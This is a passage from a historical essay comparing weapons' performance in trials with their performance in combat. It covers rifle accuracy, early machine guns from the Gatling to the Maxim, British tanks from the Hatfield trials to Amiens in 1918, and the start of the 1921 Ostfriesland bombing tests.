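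The factor is not the same for everyone. *Modelling the mobile land battle*, which Rowland wrote with L. R. Speight, reports that less effective soldiers probably contribute somewhat more in attack than in defence. Armies that inflict few casualties on their attackers tend to surrender after fewer losses of their own. *The effect of combat degradation on the urban battle* (1991) compares real fighting in towns with simulated trials and discusses two further influences, surrender and combat experience.

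### Unseen targets, haste and fear

The simplest explanation for the gap is that soldiers in battle often cannot see whom they are shooting at. In Vietnam the Australians laid 42% of their ambushes at night, and in the jungle they often fired at likely enemy positions. Salt calculated what would happen if soldiers were unsure of an enemy's position by three metres either way, about as far as a man might crawl after diving for cover. The resulting curve closely matches the combat data.

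In 23 engagements, American snipers in Vietnam using night sights hit with one shot in six at an average distance of 148 metres. Their error was about 3.2 mils, slightly less than the range line predicts for that distance, so combat does not always ruin shooting. But snipers are well trained, can see their targets and usually choose when to fire, and it is unclear from these figures which of these advantages mattered most.

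Moving targets cause large errors even when nobody is in danger. In a British trial of 1944, soldiers had an error of about 1 mil with a rested rifle at 23 metres, and 10.9 mils against a moving target at 15 metres. Australian riflemen in Vietnam had errors of 118 to 155 mils at 23 metres, more than ten times the error against the moving target. Movement can therefore explain a good part of the gap between range and combat accuracy, but not all of it.

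The effect of haste is harder to isolate. In a US Army experiment of 1962, soldiers with M14 rifles shot more accurately at 400 metres, with an error of 2.4 mils, than at 250 metres, where the error was 3.5 mils. They had the same ammunition and targets at both distances, but eight minutes at the longer one and five at the shorter. British soldiers testing the PIAT, a hand-held anti-tank weapon, hit approaching tanks less often than tanks that were crossing or driving away, and blamed a "sense of hurry". Soldiers have more reason to hurry in battle, because an enemy may show himself for only a second or two. Simon (2018), in *Engage, Destroy, Survive*, compared 133 accounts of American firefights from Korea to Afghanistan and found that several conditions recurred in every war but received little emphasis in marksmanship training.

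Police shootings allow a check on the jungle explanation, since streets have no dense vegetation. Salt's figures for the New York police imply that officers hit with only about 40% of their shots at one metre and 18% at 4.5 metres. Danger seems not to be the only possible reason, since up to 77% of these shootings took place in poor light, and in 70% of the cases in a 1981 report there was no sign that the officers had used their sights. Officers may skip the sights out of fear or because a fast, inaccurate shot is the sensible choice at that distance, and the hit rate would be the same in either case.

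Salt tentatively attributes most of the loss of accuracy at close range to hasty shooting under psychological stress. He says he cannot tell how much of the stress comes from enemy fire and how much from the enemy's presence, and only one of his combat sources gives any information about how heavily the enemy was shooting back.

Physical strain is easier to measure, and its effect is small. In one trial, exertion raised the error of men firing AR-15 rifles from 2.1 to 2.7 mils. In a Croatian trial, lack of sleep raised error by 17% for trained soldiers and 26% for untrained ones. Dupuy's combat model reduces a unit's effectiveness by 5% for each day of continuous fighting, up to a maximum of half. Tiredness might therefore halve a unit's fire, a much smaller loss than Salt and Rowland found.

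The most disputed explanation is that many soldiers do not shoot at all. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that only 15% of infantrymen fired their weapons in combat. Later historians showed that he had neither the time nor the opportunity to conduct the interviews he cited, and a study of New Zealand troops found that most had fired. Dupuy defended Marshall, partly because 15% is close to Rowland's one-seventh, and asked how many veterans would admit to not firing. The resemblance is weak evidence, because a platoon in which every man fires but hits a seventh as often would produce the same result as one in which only one man in seven fires.

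The two kinds of data can partly separate the effect of men who missed from that of men who never fired. A soldier who never fires uses no ammunition, so he cannot lower the number of hits per round. Salt's gap must therefore come from the men who did shoot. Rowland's factor concerns what whole units achieved, so soldiers who never fired could account for much of it. Dividing it between the two causes would require counts of both rounds and firers from the same battles.

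## Early machine guns, 1862 to 1914

Frightened and hurried riflemen missed, so inventors offered armies a gun on a heavy mount that two or three men could work. In an 1872 magazine article, *The Gun of the Age*, Ebenezer Rogers praised the American Gatling gun for having "no nerves to disturb" when it was aimed. The Gatling company secretly paid Rogers, a retired British officer, to lecture, but his argument was good. Armies still misjudged the machine gun. The French expected too much of theirs in 1870, and most European generals underestimated the weapon before 1914.

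### Cranks, blocks and recoil

Richard Gatling patented his gun in 1862 and had a reliable version by 1865. The gunner turned a crank to revolve six barrels, later ten, around a central shaft. Each barrel had its own bolt. As a barrel came round, a cartridge dropped into the groove behind it, and a fixed spiral track pushed the bolt forward to load the cartridge. A spring-driven striker fired it when the barrel reached the lower right of the circle. The bolt then slid back and pulled out the empty case. Each barrel had time to cool while the others fired.

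The mitrailleuse, French for "grapeshot shooter", fired in volleys. The French army's model, designed by the artillery officer Verchère de Reffye, had 25 fixed barrels in five rows. The crew locked a steel block holding 25 cartridges against the back of the barrels, and a gunner turned a crank to fire them in rapid succession. A skilled crew could fire four blocks, or 100 rounds, a minute. The gun and its carriage together weighed 855 kilograms, as much as a small cannon. A Belgian version, the Montigny, had 37 barrels and loaded from an iron plate.

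Hiram Maxim, an American who settled in Britain, removed the need for a crank in the 1880s by using the energy of the shot. The recoil drove the barrel and bolt back together for a short distance, until they unlocked. The bolt kept going, pulled out the empty case and stretched a spring, which then threw the bolt forward with a new cartridge from a belt. The gun fired as long as the gunner held the trigger, and a jacket of water cooled its single barrel.

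### What the ordnance trials counted

Testers measured rate of fire because inventors used it to sell their guns. Rogers wrote that a Gatling crew could fire a 400-round drum in a minute. In October 1873 the US Navy fired 100,000 rounds from one Gatling over three days near Annapolis, Maryland. *Manually Operated Machine Guns*, part of a US Navy history of the machine gun, quotes the official report. The crew emptied the first ten drums in 10 minutes and 48 seconds. On the second day they fired 63,600 rounds without cleaning the barrels, and the gun still shot well at 300 yards. The officer in charge reported "no derangements of any importance".

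European testers had more trouble, mostly with cartridges. The standard British cartridge had a case of rolled thin brass with an iron base. In the first English trials, the Gatling's extractor tore off the base at some point in every burst and left the rest of the case jammed in the barrel. According to a collector's page, *45 inch Gatling and Gardner*, the gun's British manufacturer, Armstrong's, also found the army's new rifle cartridge useless in it because the wide base jammed the feed. The US Navy history attributes the trouble to the ammunition rather than the gun. But soldiers have to fire whatever their army issues, so the British trials were a better guide than the Annapolis trial to how the gun would perform in British service.

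| Gun | Advertised or theoretical rounds per minute | Observed rounds per minute | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatling | 400 | 370 | Annapolis, 1873, good cartridges |
| Gatling | 300 to 500 | About 200 | Vienna trials, ill-fitting cartridges |
| Montigny | 370 | 111 | British trial, 1870, ill-fitting cartridges |
| Maxim types | Over 500 | About 250 | "Rapid fire" in combat, 1914 to 1918 |

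Testers also counted hits, and the winner depended on what they held equal. In Baden, Germany, in 1869, a Gatling and 100 picked infantrymen fired the same number of rounds at a target 800 metres away. The Gatling hit with 88% of its rounds and the infantry with 27%. In American tests against howitzers firing grapeshot, a cluster of small balls, the Gatling fired as many bullets as the howitzers fired balls and scored more hits every time. The US Army adopted the Gatling in August 1866 on the strength of the American results.

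Giving guns equal ammunition is a fair way to test accuracy, but in battle the two sides have equal time. *The Montigny Gun*, an article in the London newspaper *The Standard*, compared guns by time in August 1870, when the British army tried a Montigny at Shoeburyness on the Essex coast. It reported that the Montigny fired six volleys, or 222 bullets, in two minutes. A muzzle-loading 9-pounder field gun, using tins packed with bullets, fired about five times as many in the same time. The field gun would still have fired more bullets if the Montigny had reached its reported ten volleys a minute.

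A gun's hit rate also depended on whether misfires were counted. The Victorian Web's *Our Iron-clad fleet* describes another British trial, in which a large Gatling fired cartridges that each held 16 balls. Of the 96 cartridges, 20 misfired. The rest fired 1,216 balls, of which 628 (52%) hit the targets. If the balls in the misfired cartridges count as misses, the rate falls to 41%. Only 26 balls went right through the wood, partly because the lead was too soft.

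Distance mattered more than any of this. In 1875 the French army fired two Gatlings at a simulated artillery battalion 1,800 to 2,000 yards away. One gun hit with 11% of its shots and the other with 3%, according to Forgotten Weapons' *Hotchkiss Revolving Cannon tests*. A Hotchkiss revolving cannon, which fired small shells, hit with 70%. The Gatlings' hit rate was at least seven-eighths lower than in the Baden trial, at a little over twice the distance.

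These contests encouraged officers to think of the machine gun as a kind of cannon. After a later trial at Shoeburyness, British testers concluded that the Gatling could not match certain field guns, but that every artillery force should have some Gatlings in support. In the United States, officers argued over whether it should support the artillery or guard bridges and streets. Hardly anyone suggested giving it to the infantry.

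### The mitrailleuse in 1870

On 14 July 1870, five days before France declared war on Prussia, an MP asked whether Britain was looking into the gun that the French military so admired. The war secretary, Edward Cardwell, replied that Britain had bought one Gatling and one Montigny, partly tested them and returned them to their inventors, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Workshops at Meudon, near Paris, had been making Reffye's gun since 1865, and Emperor Napoleon III had paid for it out of secret funds. The French army now had 215, 190 of them ready for the field, and five million rounds.

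At the main trials of the French mitrailleuse, held at Satory near Versailles in 1868, testers fired the guns at distant targets from inside tents to hide them from spies. The guns worked extremely well, but the secrecy also kept the French officers who would have to use them from learning about them. In the Franco-Prussian War, inexperienced crews damaged the complicated firing mechanism, and soot from the black powder made the breech hard to close after long firing. Reffye, who developed the gun, complained in 1875 that very few officers understood it.

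Reffye designed the mitrailleuse to take over from the rifle at ranges of 1,000 to 2,500 metres and to replace grapeshot. The army called it the *canon à balles*, or bullet cannon, gave it to artillerymen and lined it up in batteries of six, often near ordinary field guns. Commanders usually kept it at least 1,400 metres from the Prussian lines, out of reach of the Prussian rifle. At that distance the crews struggled to correct their aim because they could not see where their bullets landed, whereas gunners firing shells could watch them burst. Prussian field guns could easily reach 1,400 metres, and their crews tried to destroy mitrailleuse batteries first.

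The gun's bullets also landed too close together. At Forbach on 6 August, a volley from about 600 metres put four bullets into one Prussian general, Bruno von François. On a test screen, all four would have counted as hits. If every man hit took four bullets, 25 perfect shots would put only about six men out of action.

The mitrailleuse did much better when the Prussians attacked. At Gravelotte on 18 August, French troops held a ridge and the Prussians advanced uphill in dense masses. A battery under a Captain Barbe found the range quickly and cut down the infantry. Welsh quotes an eyewitness, Conway, who could pick out the "curious grunting roll of the mitrailleuse" through the roar of the artillery. Other batteries had done similar damage at Mars-la-Tour two days earlier. In both battles the crews had a large, visible target and enough time to adjust their fire.

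After the war, analysts concluded that the French infantry's Chassepot rifle had caused far more casualties than the mitrailleuse, but this is a poor measure of the gun. The French had about 100,000 Chassepots in action and never more than 200 mitrailleuses. If each rifleman fired eight rounds a minute and each mitrailleuse 100, the mitrailleuses fired about 2.5% of the bullets. The mitrailleuse could therefore have seemed useless even if its bullets were as deadly as the rifle's.

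Few observers made that allowance. The American general William Hazen, who had watched the war, wrote that the gun would "hardly become a permanent military arm". The evidence supported only the narrower conclusion that a rapid-firing gun should not be used against artillery in the open.

### Colonial wars

Machine guns were next tested in Africa and Asia, and the first results were bad. *Small Wars*, a manual by the British officer C. E. Callwell, lists four battles in which they jammed: Ulundi in the Zulu War of 1879, Abu Klea and Tofrek in the Sudan in 1885, and Dogali in Eritrea in 1887. The guns were much less reliable in these battles than in the 100,000-round trial at Annapolis. Weak cartridges, sand and rough handling are likely causes. Callwell thought an unreliable gun was more dangerous than none, because a commander who had seen it work when little was at stake would then rely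 on it at a vital point.

The Maxim was lighter and jammed less. During a reconnaissance before the battle of the Atbara, in the Sudan in 1898, enemy horsemen tried to surround a British-led force, and four machine guns kept them from charging into it. Together the guns fired 4,000 rounds, about two minutes of continuous fire each. That September, at Omdurman, an army of about 25,000 under Herbert Kitchener faced roughly 50,000 Sudanese, who attacked across open ground. More than 10,000 Sudanese and fewer than 50 of Kitchener's men died. Kitchener also had dozens of artillery pieces and thousands of modern rifles, so nobody knows how many Sudanese the Maxims killed.

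Callwell wrote that a machine gun needed an open field of fire and a clear target "almost more" than artillery did. In hills it was poor at picking off scattered individuals, and in thick bush the enemy could shoot the crew at close range. During one fight on the Shangani river, in what is now Zimbabwe, the troops had to stay for a while in a bad position because moving would have put their machine guns out of action. In defence, though, Callwell thought the guns could hardly fail to be valuable.

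European armies therefore had some sound reasons to discount these battles. Zulu and Sudanese forces attacked in masses, which was Callwell's best case for the guns, and few European officers expected a European enemy to do so. Colonial opponents also had little artillery, which had wrecked the mitrailleuses in 1870. Other reasons were less sound. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Machine Guns* (1942), many soldiers of the late nineteenth century thought it wrong to use machine guns against "civilized troops", but that scruple had no bearing on what the guns could do.

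### Manchuria and the argument about neglect

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905 answered most of the objections. Two large modern armies, both with machine guns and artillery, fought in Manchuria while officers from most of the later combatants of the First World War observed. In *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*, a US Army staff college thesis, Kenda (2005) calls the war the best preview any army could have had. He argues that the armies of Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the United States still failed to adapt their tactics, and that the machine gun's effect in 1914 surprised them completely.

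Historians disagree about why. In *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), John Ellis blamed a military culture in which officers believed that men, not machines, decided battles, and would not accept that a mechanism could defeat a cavalry charge or a bayonet attack. David Armstrong, who studied the US Army, found more practical doubts. The American observers' reports from Manchuria did not persuade the War Department, because the gun used a lot of ammunition, hit with few of its rounds, broke down and needed an accurate estimate of the range. The complaint about ammunition was forty years old. Major Fosbery, a British officer, had made it after watching a hand-cranked American gun in the 1860s fire until molten metal dripped from the muzzle.

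Purchasing records suggest that armies did not ignore the machine gun. Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museum writes in *Machine Gun* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that by 1914 all the major combatants had equipped their armies with machine guns on a similar scale. The success of Russian and Japanese guns in Manchuria had sped up the buying. Russia alone entered the First World War with 5,000. Germany adopted the weapon late but got better results in 1914 by grouping its guns at regimental level and firing at long range. These tactics were so effective that its enemies thought it had far more guns than they did.

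Some officers were also working on how to use machine guns. *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War* (Kenny, 2017) traces Allied doctrine back to John Henry Parker, an American who took a Gatling detachment to Cuba in 1898 over his immediate superior's objections. Parker used the guns to support an attack, and the British officer R. V. K. Applin had taken up his ideas by 1910.

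Ellis's explanation therefore works poorly for purchasing and better for tactics. Armies bought the gun but did not work out how it would affect their own plans for attack. They also bought too few. On the Marne in 1914 the Germans had 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front, and in the same area in 1918 they had 31.5.

### A gun in a trench

Once both sides dug in during the autumn of 1914, machine guns were more effective than the mitrailleuse had ever been. A gun low in a trench was much harder for artillery to find than one on a wheeled carriage in an open field. Its weight no longer mattered much, and its crew could study the ground in front for weeks. Cornish explains that at 600 metres or less a crew could fix its fire along a line on which the bullets never rose above a man's head. Neighbouring guns could cross their fire in front of the trench, so attackers had to walk through it.

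A rough calculation shows how little aiming this took. A man 0.3 metres deep, walking at 1.5 metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to cross the line of fire. A gun firing 500 rounds a minute sends an average of 1.7 bullets along the line in that time, which gives about an 80% chance of at least one hit. Crews fired in bursts, averaging 250 rounds a minute, so the gun was silent about half the time and the chance falls to about 40%. A second line of fire raises it to about 65%. Riflemen would have needed about 100 aimed shots for a 40% chance, at the 0.5% hit rate that Salt's figures imply for combat at 100 metres.

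The estimate assumes flat ground and a lone man, since in a crowd some bodies shield others. But the crew does not have to see him, judge his distance or keep steady hands, which riflemen had failed to do. Rogers had advertised this advantage in 1872, although it depended on a fixed mount and a prepared position as well as on the mechanism.

Crossed machine-gun fire was devastating at Loos on 26 September 1915 and on the Somme on 1 July 1916. The British army lost about 57,000 men on the Somme that day, of whom about 19,000 died. Artillery also caused many of these losses, and it killed more men over the whole war than any other weapon. No army counted machine-gun wounds separately, so the gun's share of the casualties is unknown. Cornish thinks people commonly overestimate it. The gun probably did more to stop attacks than the deaths alone suggest, because it also halted men who lay down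 to avoid the bullets.

Tracy, in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, notes that British leaders were slow to see how much machine guns strengthened entrenched defences, and that the armies on the Western Front needed several years to learn to attack again by combining different weapons, eventually including the tank. The British began putting their heavy machine guns into a separate corps in October 1915. Its gunners worked out how to fire over the heads of their own infantry at areas chosen from maps, and used the method at Vimy and Messines in 1917. Like the French in 1870, they fired at long range at men they often could not see, but they had accurate maps, careful mathematics and a new purpose, to make a piece of ground too dangerous to cross.

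The ordnance trials measured rate of fire well. The Gatling could fire about 400 rounds a minute, and gas-operated or electric successors could fire faster. An electrically driven Gatling reached 3,000 rounds a minute in tests by the 1890s, but no army adopted it. The trials could not measure a gun's value in defending a trench, because the gunners fired at screens 800 metres away, not at soldiers who could advance, take cover or turn back. The usual score, hits per round, also penalised a gun whose fire kept the attackers in their own trench.

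## Tanks, 1916 to 1918

By 1915 infantry on the Western Front could seldom cross open ground in front of entrenched machine guns, because belts of barbed wire held them in the line of fire. Shells could cut the wire, but a long bombardment warned the defenders and churned up the ground the attackers had to cross. The British developed the tank, an armoured vehicle on continuous tracks, to flatten wire, cross trenches and bring its own guns close to the enemy's. Ernest Swinton, an army engineer who had campaigned for the idea and soon commanded the first tank unit, wrote in February 1916 that tanks were mainly for destroying machine guns and could not win battles alone. The prototype had just passed every test its makers set, but in the first tank battle, that September, fewer than four tanks in ten did anything useful.

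### Hatfield Park

The prototype, nicknamed Mother, was 9.5 metres long, weighed about 29 tonnes and had armour 6 to 12 millimetres thick. An Admiralty committee had developed it under Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, the navy's chief ship designer. Winston Churchill had backed the work while he was navy minister. In January 1916 the committee sent Mother by rail to Hatfield, and a crew drove it by night to a private park that was close to London and easy to guard.

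Soldiers and volunteers had dug a test course for the tank. The formal requirement was only that it climb a parapet 1.4 metres high and cross a gap 1.5 metres wide. A second part of the course was meant to resemble active service. The tank drove about 100 metres at full speed and climbed over a copy of the British defences, which the organisers had lowered to let it pass. It then went through wire, across two small shell craters and some waterlogged ground, through more wire and over a copy of the German defences.

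The Tank Museum's *The First Tank Trials at Hatfield* describes three showings of the tank. The first, on 29 January, was for people who had helped develop it. Ministers and generals came on 2 February, and King George V on 8 February. At the second showing, the tank crossed a trench more than 2.7 metres wide, its first attempt at one that wide, because the war secretary, Lord Kitchener, wanted to see it done.

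Kitchener still called the tank a "pretty mechanical toy". Colonel Crompton, an engineer who had worked on earlier designs, said only that it was "not bad". Others were delighted. A naval officer kept telling people that Britain needed 3,000 of them, and the chancellor, Reginald McKenna, called it the best investment he had seen. Sir William Robertson, the head of the army, left the demonstration early but said that orders should go out at once. The National Army Museum dates the first order, for 100 tanks, to 12 February. The army raised the order to 150 in April.

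Hatfield was a good test of whether a tank could cross obstacles, but not of how long one could keep going, since the longest stage was an optional half-mile drive across the park. The makers ran a single machine that they had prepared themselves, and nobody fired at it. Swinton warned in his February paper that any direct hit from a howitzer would destroy a tank, and that field guns would probably stop one with anything but a glancing hit.

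### Flers–Courcelette, 15 September 1916

The army tried something closer to an operational test that summer. On an estate at Elveden, in eastern England, engineers dug a copy of part of the front, two kilometres wide and more than three deep. In July, 20 tanks advanced across part of it, followed by infantry, while Robertson and the politician David Lloyd George watched. But the tanks arrived late from the factories, and the headquarters in France wanted them quickly, so the crews had little chance to practise tactics there. When an officer went to France in August to ask how the army planned to use tanks, nobody could tell him.

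On 15 September 1916 the British attacked on the Somme with every tank they could get forward. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* gives the first three counts below.

| Stage | Tanks | Share of those allotted |
|---|---|---|
| Allotted to the attack | 49 | 100% |
| Reached the starting line | 32 | 65% |
| Went into action | 18 | 37% |
| Got ahead of the infantry | 9 | 18% |

Of the 17 tanks that missed the start, some broke down and others "ditched", the crews' word for getting stuck in a trench, a shell hole or mud. After the start, nine more broke down and five more ditched, so breakdowns and ditching removed 31 of the 49 tanks. Ten more tanks in reserve were all mechanically unfit, and counting them lowers the share that went into action from 37% to 31%. Enemy fire then temporarily disabled ten tanks and slightly damaged seven.

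The design explains many of these failures. The driver steered with a pair of tail wheels, using a cable that stretched and slipped. To change to a higher gear range, he had to signal to two men behind him, who shifted a gearbox on each side. Petrol flowed to the engine by gravity, so a tank that tipped nose-down into a hole could lose its fuel supply just when it needed power to climb out. The first model, the Mark I, could reach about 6 kilometres an hour on flat ground, about 2 among trenches, and less than 1 in the dark.

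The tanks that kept going could be very effective. One stopped across a German trench, fired along it, then drove behind it, and 300 men surrendered. Another destroyed a field gun near Gueudecourt before a shell set the tank on fire, and only two of its crew got back. On 26 September a single tank with infantry following cleared nearly 1,400 metres of trench. The British took 370 prisoners there and lost five men.

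Twelve other tanks took part in the attacks of 25 and 26 September, and nine of them got stuck in shell holes. On 13 November, after heavy rain, all five tanks that attacked along the river Ancre got stuck. Two more got stuck there the next day, but they were within range of a German strongpoint, and their crews kept firing until the garrison surrendered and 400 prisoners came out.

If the Hatfield demonstration counts as a 100% success rate, the degradation factor at Flers is 2.7 for tanks that went into action and 5.4 for tanks that led the infantry. The comparison is loose because Hatfield tested one machine on obstacles alone, while at Flers every tank also had to reach the start. Tanks failed in the battle at the two stages the demonstration had left out, the drive to the start and the drive across real shell holes.

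### Cambrai, November 1917

The Tank Corps, as the force was now called, chose the ground for the next large attack. The front near Cambrai ran through open, rolling country that artillery had barely touched. On 20 November 1917 the British sent forward 378 fighting tanks and 98 others that carried supplies, wireless sets or gear for dragging away wire. Six infantry divisions and 1,000 guns took part. The gunners fired no preliminary bombardment or ranging shots, so the ground stayed firm and the Germans had only a few minutes' warning.

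The German trenches there were themselves a countermeasure, because many were over 3.7 metres wide and the Mark IV tank of 1917 could span only 3 metres. The Mark I had managed 3.5 because wheels on its tail held up its rear as it crossed, but the army had removed the troublesome tails at the end of 1916. To get tanks across, workshops chained bundles of brushwood into rolls 1.4 metres thick, and each tank carried one on its nose.

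A tank could drop its roll only once, so the staff worked out a drill for groups of three. The first tank crushed the wire, turned left in front of the trench and fired into it. The second dropped its roll into the trench, crossed on it and turned left along the far side. The third crossed on the same roll, went on to the next trench and dropped its own. The first tank then crossed both rolls, still carrying its own. Infantry had practised following the tanks in single file through the gaps in the wire.

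The attack at Cambrai in November 1917 advanced about 9 kilometres in 12 hours, a distance that had taken three months near Ypres earlier that year. The British captured 8,000 men and 100 guns, and the two attacking corps lost a little over 4,000 men on the first day. By the usual count, 179 tanks were out of action by nightfall. Of these, 71 had broken down, 43 had ditched and 65 had been knocked out by enemy fire. The crews of the remaining tanks were too tired to go on, and the Tank Corps had no reserve. Only 49 tanks attacked the next day.

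The tanks suffered their worst losses to gunfire at the village of Flesquières, where the infantry were some way behind them. As the tanks came over the crest one after another, German field guns hit them at short range. Machine-gunners in the ruins then held up the infantry until nightfall.

On 30 November the Germans counterattacked both sides of the bulge that the attack had made in the front. The northern attack failed. The southern one broke through with support from low-flying aircraft and heavy mortar fire, but one brigade got 73 worn tanks into the fight by the next morning and helped to stop it. The Germans won back nearly all the positions they had lost, according to a 1932 Spectator review of Swinton's memoirs. The tanks had done what the planners wanted on the first day, but the battle changed little because there were no fresh tanks or infantry to use the opening.

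### Amiens, August 1918

By the summer of 1918 the Tank Corps had the Mark V, which one man could drive, and the Whippet, a lighter and faster tank. At Amiens on 8 August, 415 of the 420 fighting tanks allotted to the attack went into action, or 99%, compared with 37% at Flers. The infantry and tanks advanced up to 12 kilometres. Chappelle's *The Canadian Attack at Amiens, 8–11 August 1918* puts the day's losses at about 8,800 for the British Fourth Army and 26,000 to 27,000 for the Germans, most of them prisoners.

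The number of tanks then fell sharply. Tank Corps records used in *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (Blaber, 2015) give a slightly higher total for the first day, 430, and only 38 for 11 August. 1914-1918-online gives six working tanks on 12 August.

| Date | Tanks in action | Put out of action by enemy fire |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | 415 to 430 | About 100 |
| 9 August | 145 | 39 |
| 10 August | 67 | 30 |
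| 11 August | 38 | No separate figure |
| 12 August | 6 still working | No separate figure |

The force shrank by about 280 tanks between the first day and the second, but enemy fire had stopped only about 100 of them. The other 180 or so had broken down, ditched, run out of petrol or been left without a crew able to operate them, and no surviving record gives a figure for each cause.

Crew exhaustion alone could have caused most of the drop. Blaber reports that a crew could generally fight for eight hours and then needed 48 hours' rest, because the Mark V drew its own exhaust fumes inside. By that estimate, a crew that started at dawn on 8 August would not have been fit to fight again until the 10th. One Whippet spent most of the first day alone behind the German lines, shooting at retreating columns. Petrol leaked from cans on its roof, and the heat and fumes grew so bad that the three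 men had to breathe through the mouthpieces of their gas masks. A shell later set the tank on fire.

Wear also reduced the number of working tanks. Hugh Elles, who commanded the Tank Corps, estimated that a Mark V would run for only about 320 kilometres before its track wheels and bushings gave out. The deepest one-day advance at Amiens used up 4% of that life, in addition to what training and the drive to the front had already used. The factories delivered too few spare parts, and workshops probably stripped damaged tanks to repair others.

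The records list 687 tanks engaged in the battle and 193 knocked out, a loss of 28%. But the daily counts add up to about 680, so the 687 probably counts each tank once for every day it fought. If so, fire knocked out about 28% of tanks per day of action, and the 193 losses equal about 45% of the 430 tanks that started. Knocked-out tanks were also seldom lost for good. Of the 582 tanks that the army salvaged between 8 August and 27 September, only 14 were beyond repair. One tank went from the battlefield to the workshop and back three times in five weeks.

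### Countermeasures and joint attacks

The ordinary field gun, which the Germans already had, stopped most tanks. Armour-piercing bullets from rifles and machine guns also did damage at Flers, according to Cheshire Roll's *Battle of Flers Courcelette*. The British gave the Mark IV thicker armour against bullets. They also tested plates up to five centimetres thick in 1916 and ordered a double engine for a tank that could resist shells, but they never finished the tank because they judged mobility the better protection. To cross wide trenches, they used rolls of brushwood and later built a longer version of the Mark V.

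German commanders were slow to organise these defences. After Amiens, a divisional order made fighting tanks the artillery's main job, and in September headquarters gave messages about tanks priority over all others. Blaber finds that fire knocked out about 25% of the tanks engaged in August and about 40% in September. On 29 September, German guns scored direct hits on 32 of one brigade's 56 tanks.

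The British used the same Mark V tank in both months, so its design cannot explain the change. The Germans were better prepared, and the British were now sending tanks forward a few at a time, often with infantry who had never trained with them. One battalion that attacked on 21 September learned the details at four o'clock the previous afternoon. Eight of its 11 tanks reached the start, and six were knocked out.

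J. F. C. Fuller, a Tank Corps staff officer, described the remedy as mutual protection, with tanks silencing the machine guns that stopped the infantry and infantry silencing the field guns that stopped the tanks. Two actions at Amiens fit this. On 9 August, near Framerville, riflemen shot at the German gunners whenever tanks came into the gunners' view, and guns hit one of 13 tanks. The next day 43 tanks attacked in daylight without smoke, and guns hit 23. The second attack also met a stubborn and better-prepared defence, so infantry support was probably only one reason for the difference.

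Artillery and aircraft also protected the tanks. At Amiens most of the heavy guns fired at German batteries, since the tanks could crush the wire. Aircraft flew over the front before dawn to drown the noise of the tanks' engines, and later in August a fighter squadron joined the Tank Corps to attack anti-tank guns. Fog hid the tanks on the first morning at both Cambrai and Amiens, which was partly luck.

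Fear of tanks also had an effect that counts of hits cannot measure. In March 1918 British troops in several places retreated because of a rumour that German tanks were coming, although the Germans had very few. German officers captured later that year often explained that the tanks had arrived and there was nothing they could do. Some were surely making excuses, since German reports blamed masses of tanks even where only a handful had attacked.

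### Were tanks used too early?

Swinton argued in a paper of February 1916 that tanks should not go into battle in "driblets" as the factories produced them. The army should keep them secret until it could launch them all in one great attack, because no later attempt would have the same chance of surprise. D'Eyncourt and Albert Stern, who ran production, urged Robertson to wait until the spring of 1917. In August 1916 Stern warned the minister of munitions that sending out half-equipped machines was "courting disaster". The French, who were building their own tanks, also begged for a delay.

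Churchill agreed, complaining that his "poor land battleships" had been "let off prematurely on a petty scale" (History Learning, *The Battle of Flers*). Blaber reports that Churchill's later history of the war argued that the army had squandered the tanks' impact before more were available. The International Churchill Society (2016) describes his chapter on the Somme as a savage attack on the high command.

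Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army in France, had reasons for refusing to hold tanks back. His troops had lost heavily since July and gained little, their morale was at risk, and he wanted to use anything that might help. Two days after Flers he said that the attack had succeeded wherever tanks advanced and failed where they did not, and he soon asked for 1,000 more. His claim was weak evidence that tanks had made the difference, since they probably got furthest where the ground and the defences were easiest. But his praise and his request do not fit Swinton's belief, reported in the *Spectator* review, that headquarters thought of the tank as a civilian toy. Blaber also finds no sign that Haig was against tanks.

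The strongest reply to Churchill is that waiting for a thousand tanks would have kept them out of battle until at least late 1917. At the end of September 1916 only about 40 more tanks were nearly ready. The supply department promised about 350 by January, but it built only 100 of the next two models before production switched to the Mark IV. It missed its forecasts for the rest of the war, and British factories delivered 1,282 fighting tanks in all of 1918. The thousand would also probably have been Mark I machines with their faults uncorrected.

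Defenders of the early use are partly right that only battle could expose the tanks' faults. After Flers the designers dropped the steering tail, moved the petrol and improved the view from inside. But breakdown and ditching caused most of the failures, and a few weeks of hard driving over shelled ground at Elveden would have revealed both problems. Stern had asked for time to equip the tanks properly. Battle was necessary for learning how German gunners would react and for convincing doubters. Even J. L. Breton, the French minister who complained bitterly that the British had thrown away the surprise, conceded that they had persuaded the most sceptical.

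Surprise was easier to regain than Swinton expected. Tanks surprised the Germans at Cambrai, 14 months after Flers, and again at Amiens, nearly two years after it. Hiding the time and place of an attack, with no bombardment beforehand, mattered more than hiding the existence of the tank. The tanks' poor first showing may even have helped, because it gave German commanders little reason to respond quickly. As late as February 1918 their commander-in-chief, Paul von Hindenburg, reportedly said he did not think tanks were any use.

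In the autumn of 1918 the Tank Corps faced the same choice between using its tanks and saving them. Blaber argues that it held back men and machines to prepare for a mass offensive in 1919, and that it could have sent more to the front, but not enough to make much difference. On 9 November, two days before the war ended, the fighting brigades had 240 tanks and the training schools had 205.

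## Bombers, 1921 to 1945

Between the world wars, air officers and government officials predicted that aircraft would sink battleships, that crews would hit a single factory from miles up, and that a few weeks of raids would kill hundreds of thousands of civilians. Aircraft did sink battleships, but seldom by the method used in the best-known test. Crews hit small targets far less often in combat than in practice, and a ton of bombs dropped on a British city caused about a third of the casualties that officials had expected.

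### The *Ostfriesland* and ships that moved

In July 1921 the US Army and Navy spent two days bombing the *Ostfriesland*, a surrendered German battleship, off the coast of Virginia. Brigadier General William Mitchell, who led the Army's bombers, wanted an independent air force and hoped to prove that aircraft had made battleships obsolete. *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), by the Navy officer who commanded the fleet's aircraft, gives counts from the bombing.

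| Weight of bomb | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|
| 250 pounds | 33 | 8 |
| 550 pounds | 8 | 4 |
| 600 pounds | 11 | 1 |
| 1,000 pounds | 5 | 3 |
| 2,000 pounds | 7 | 0 |
| All | 64 | 16 |

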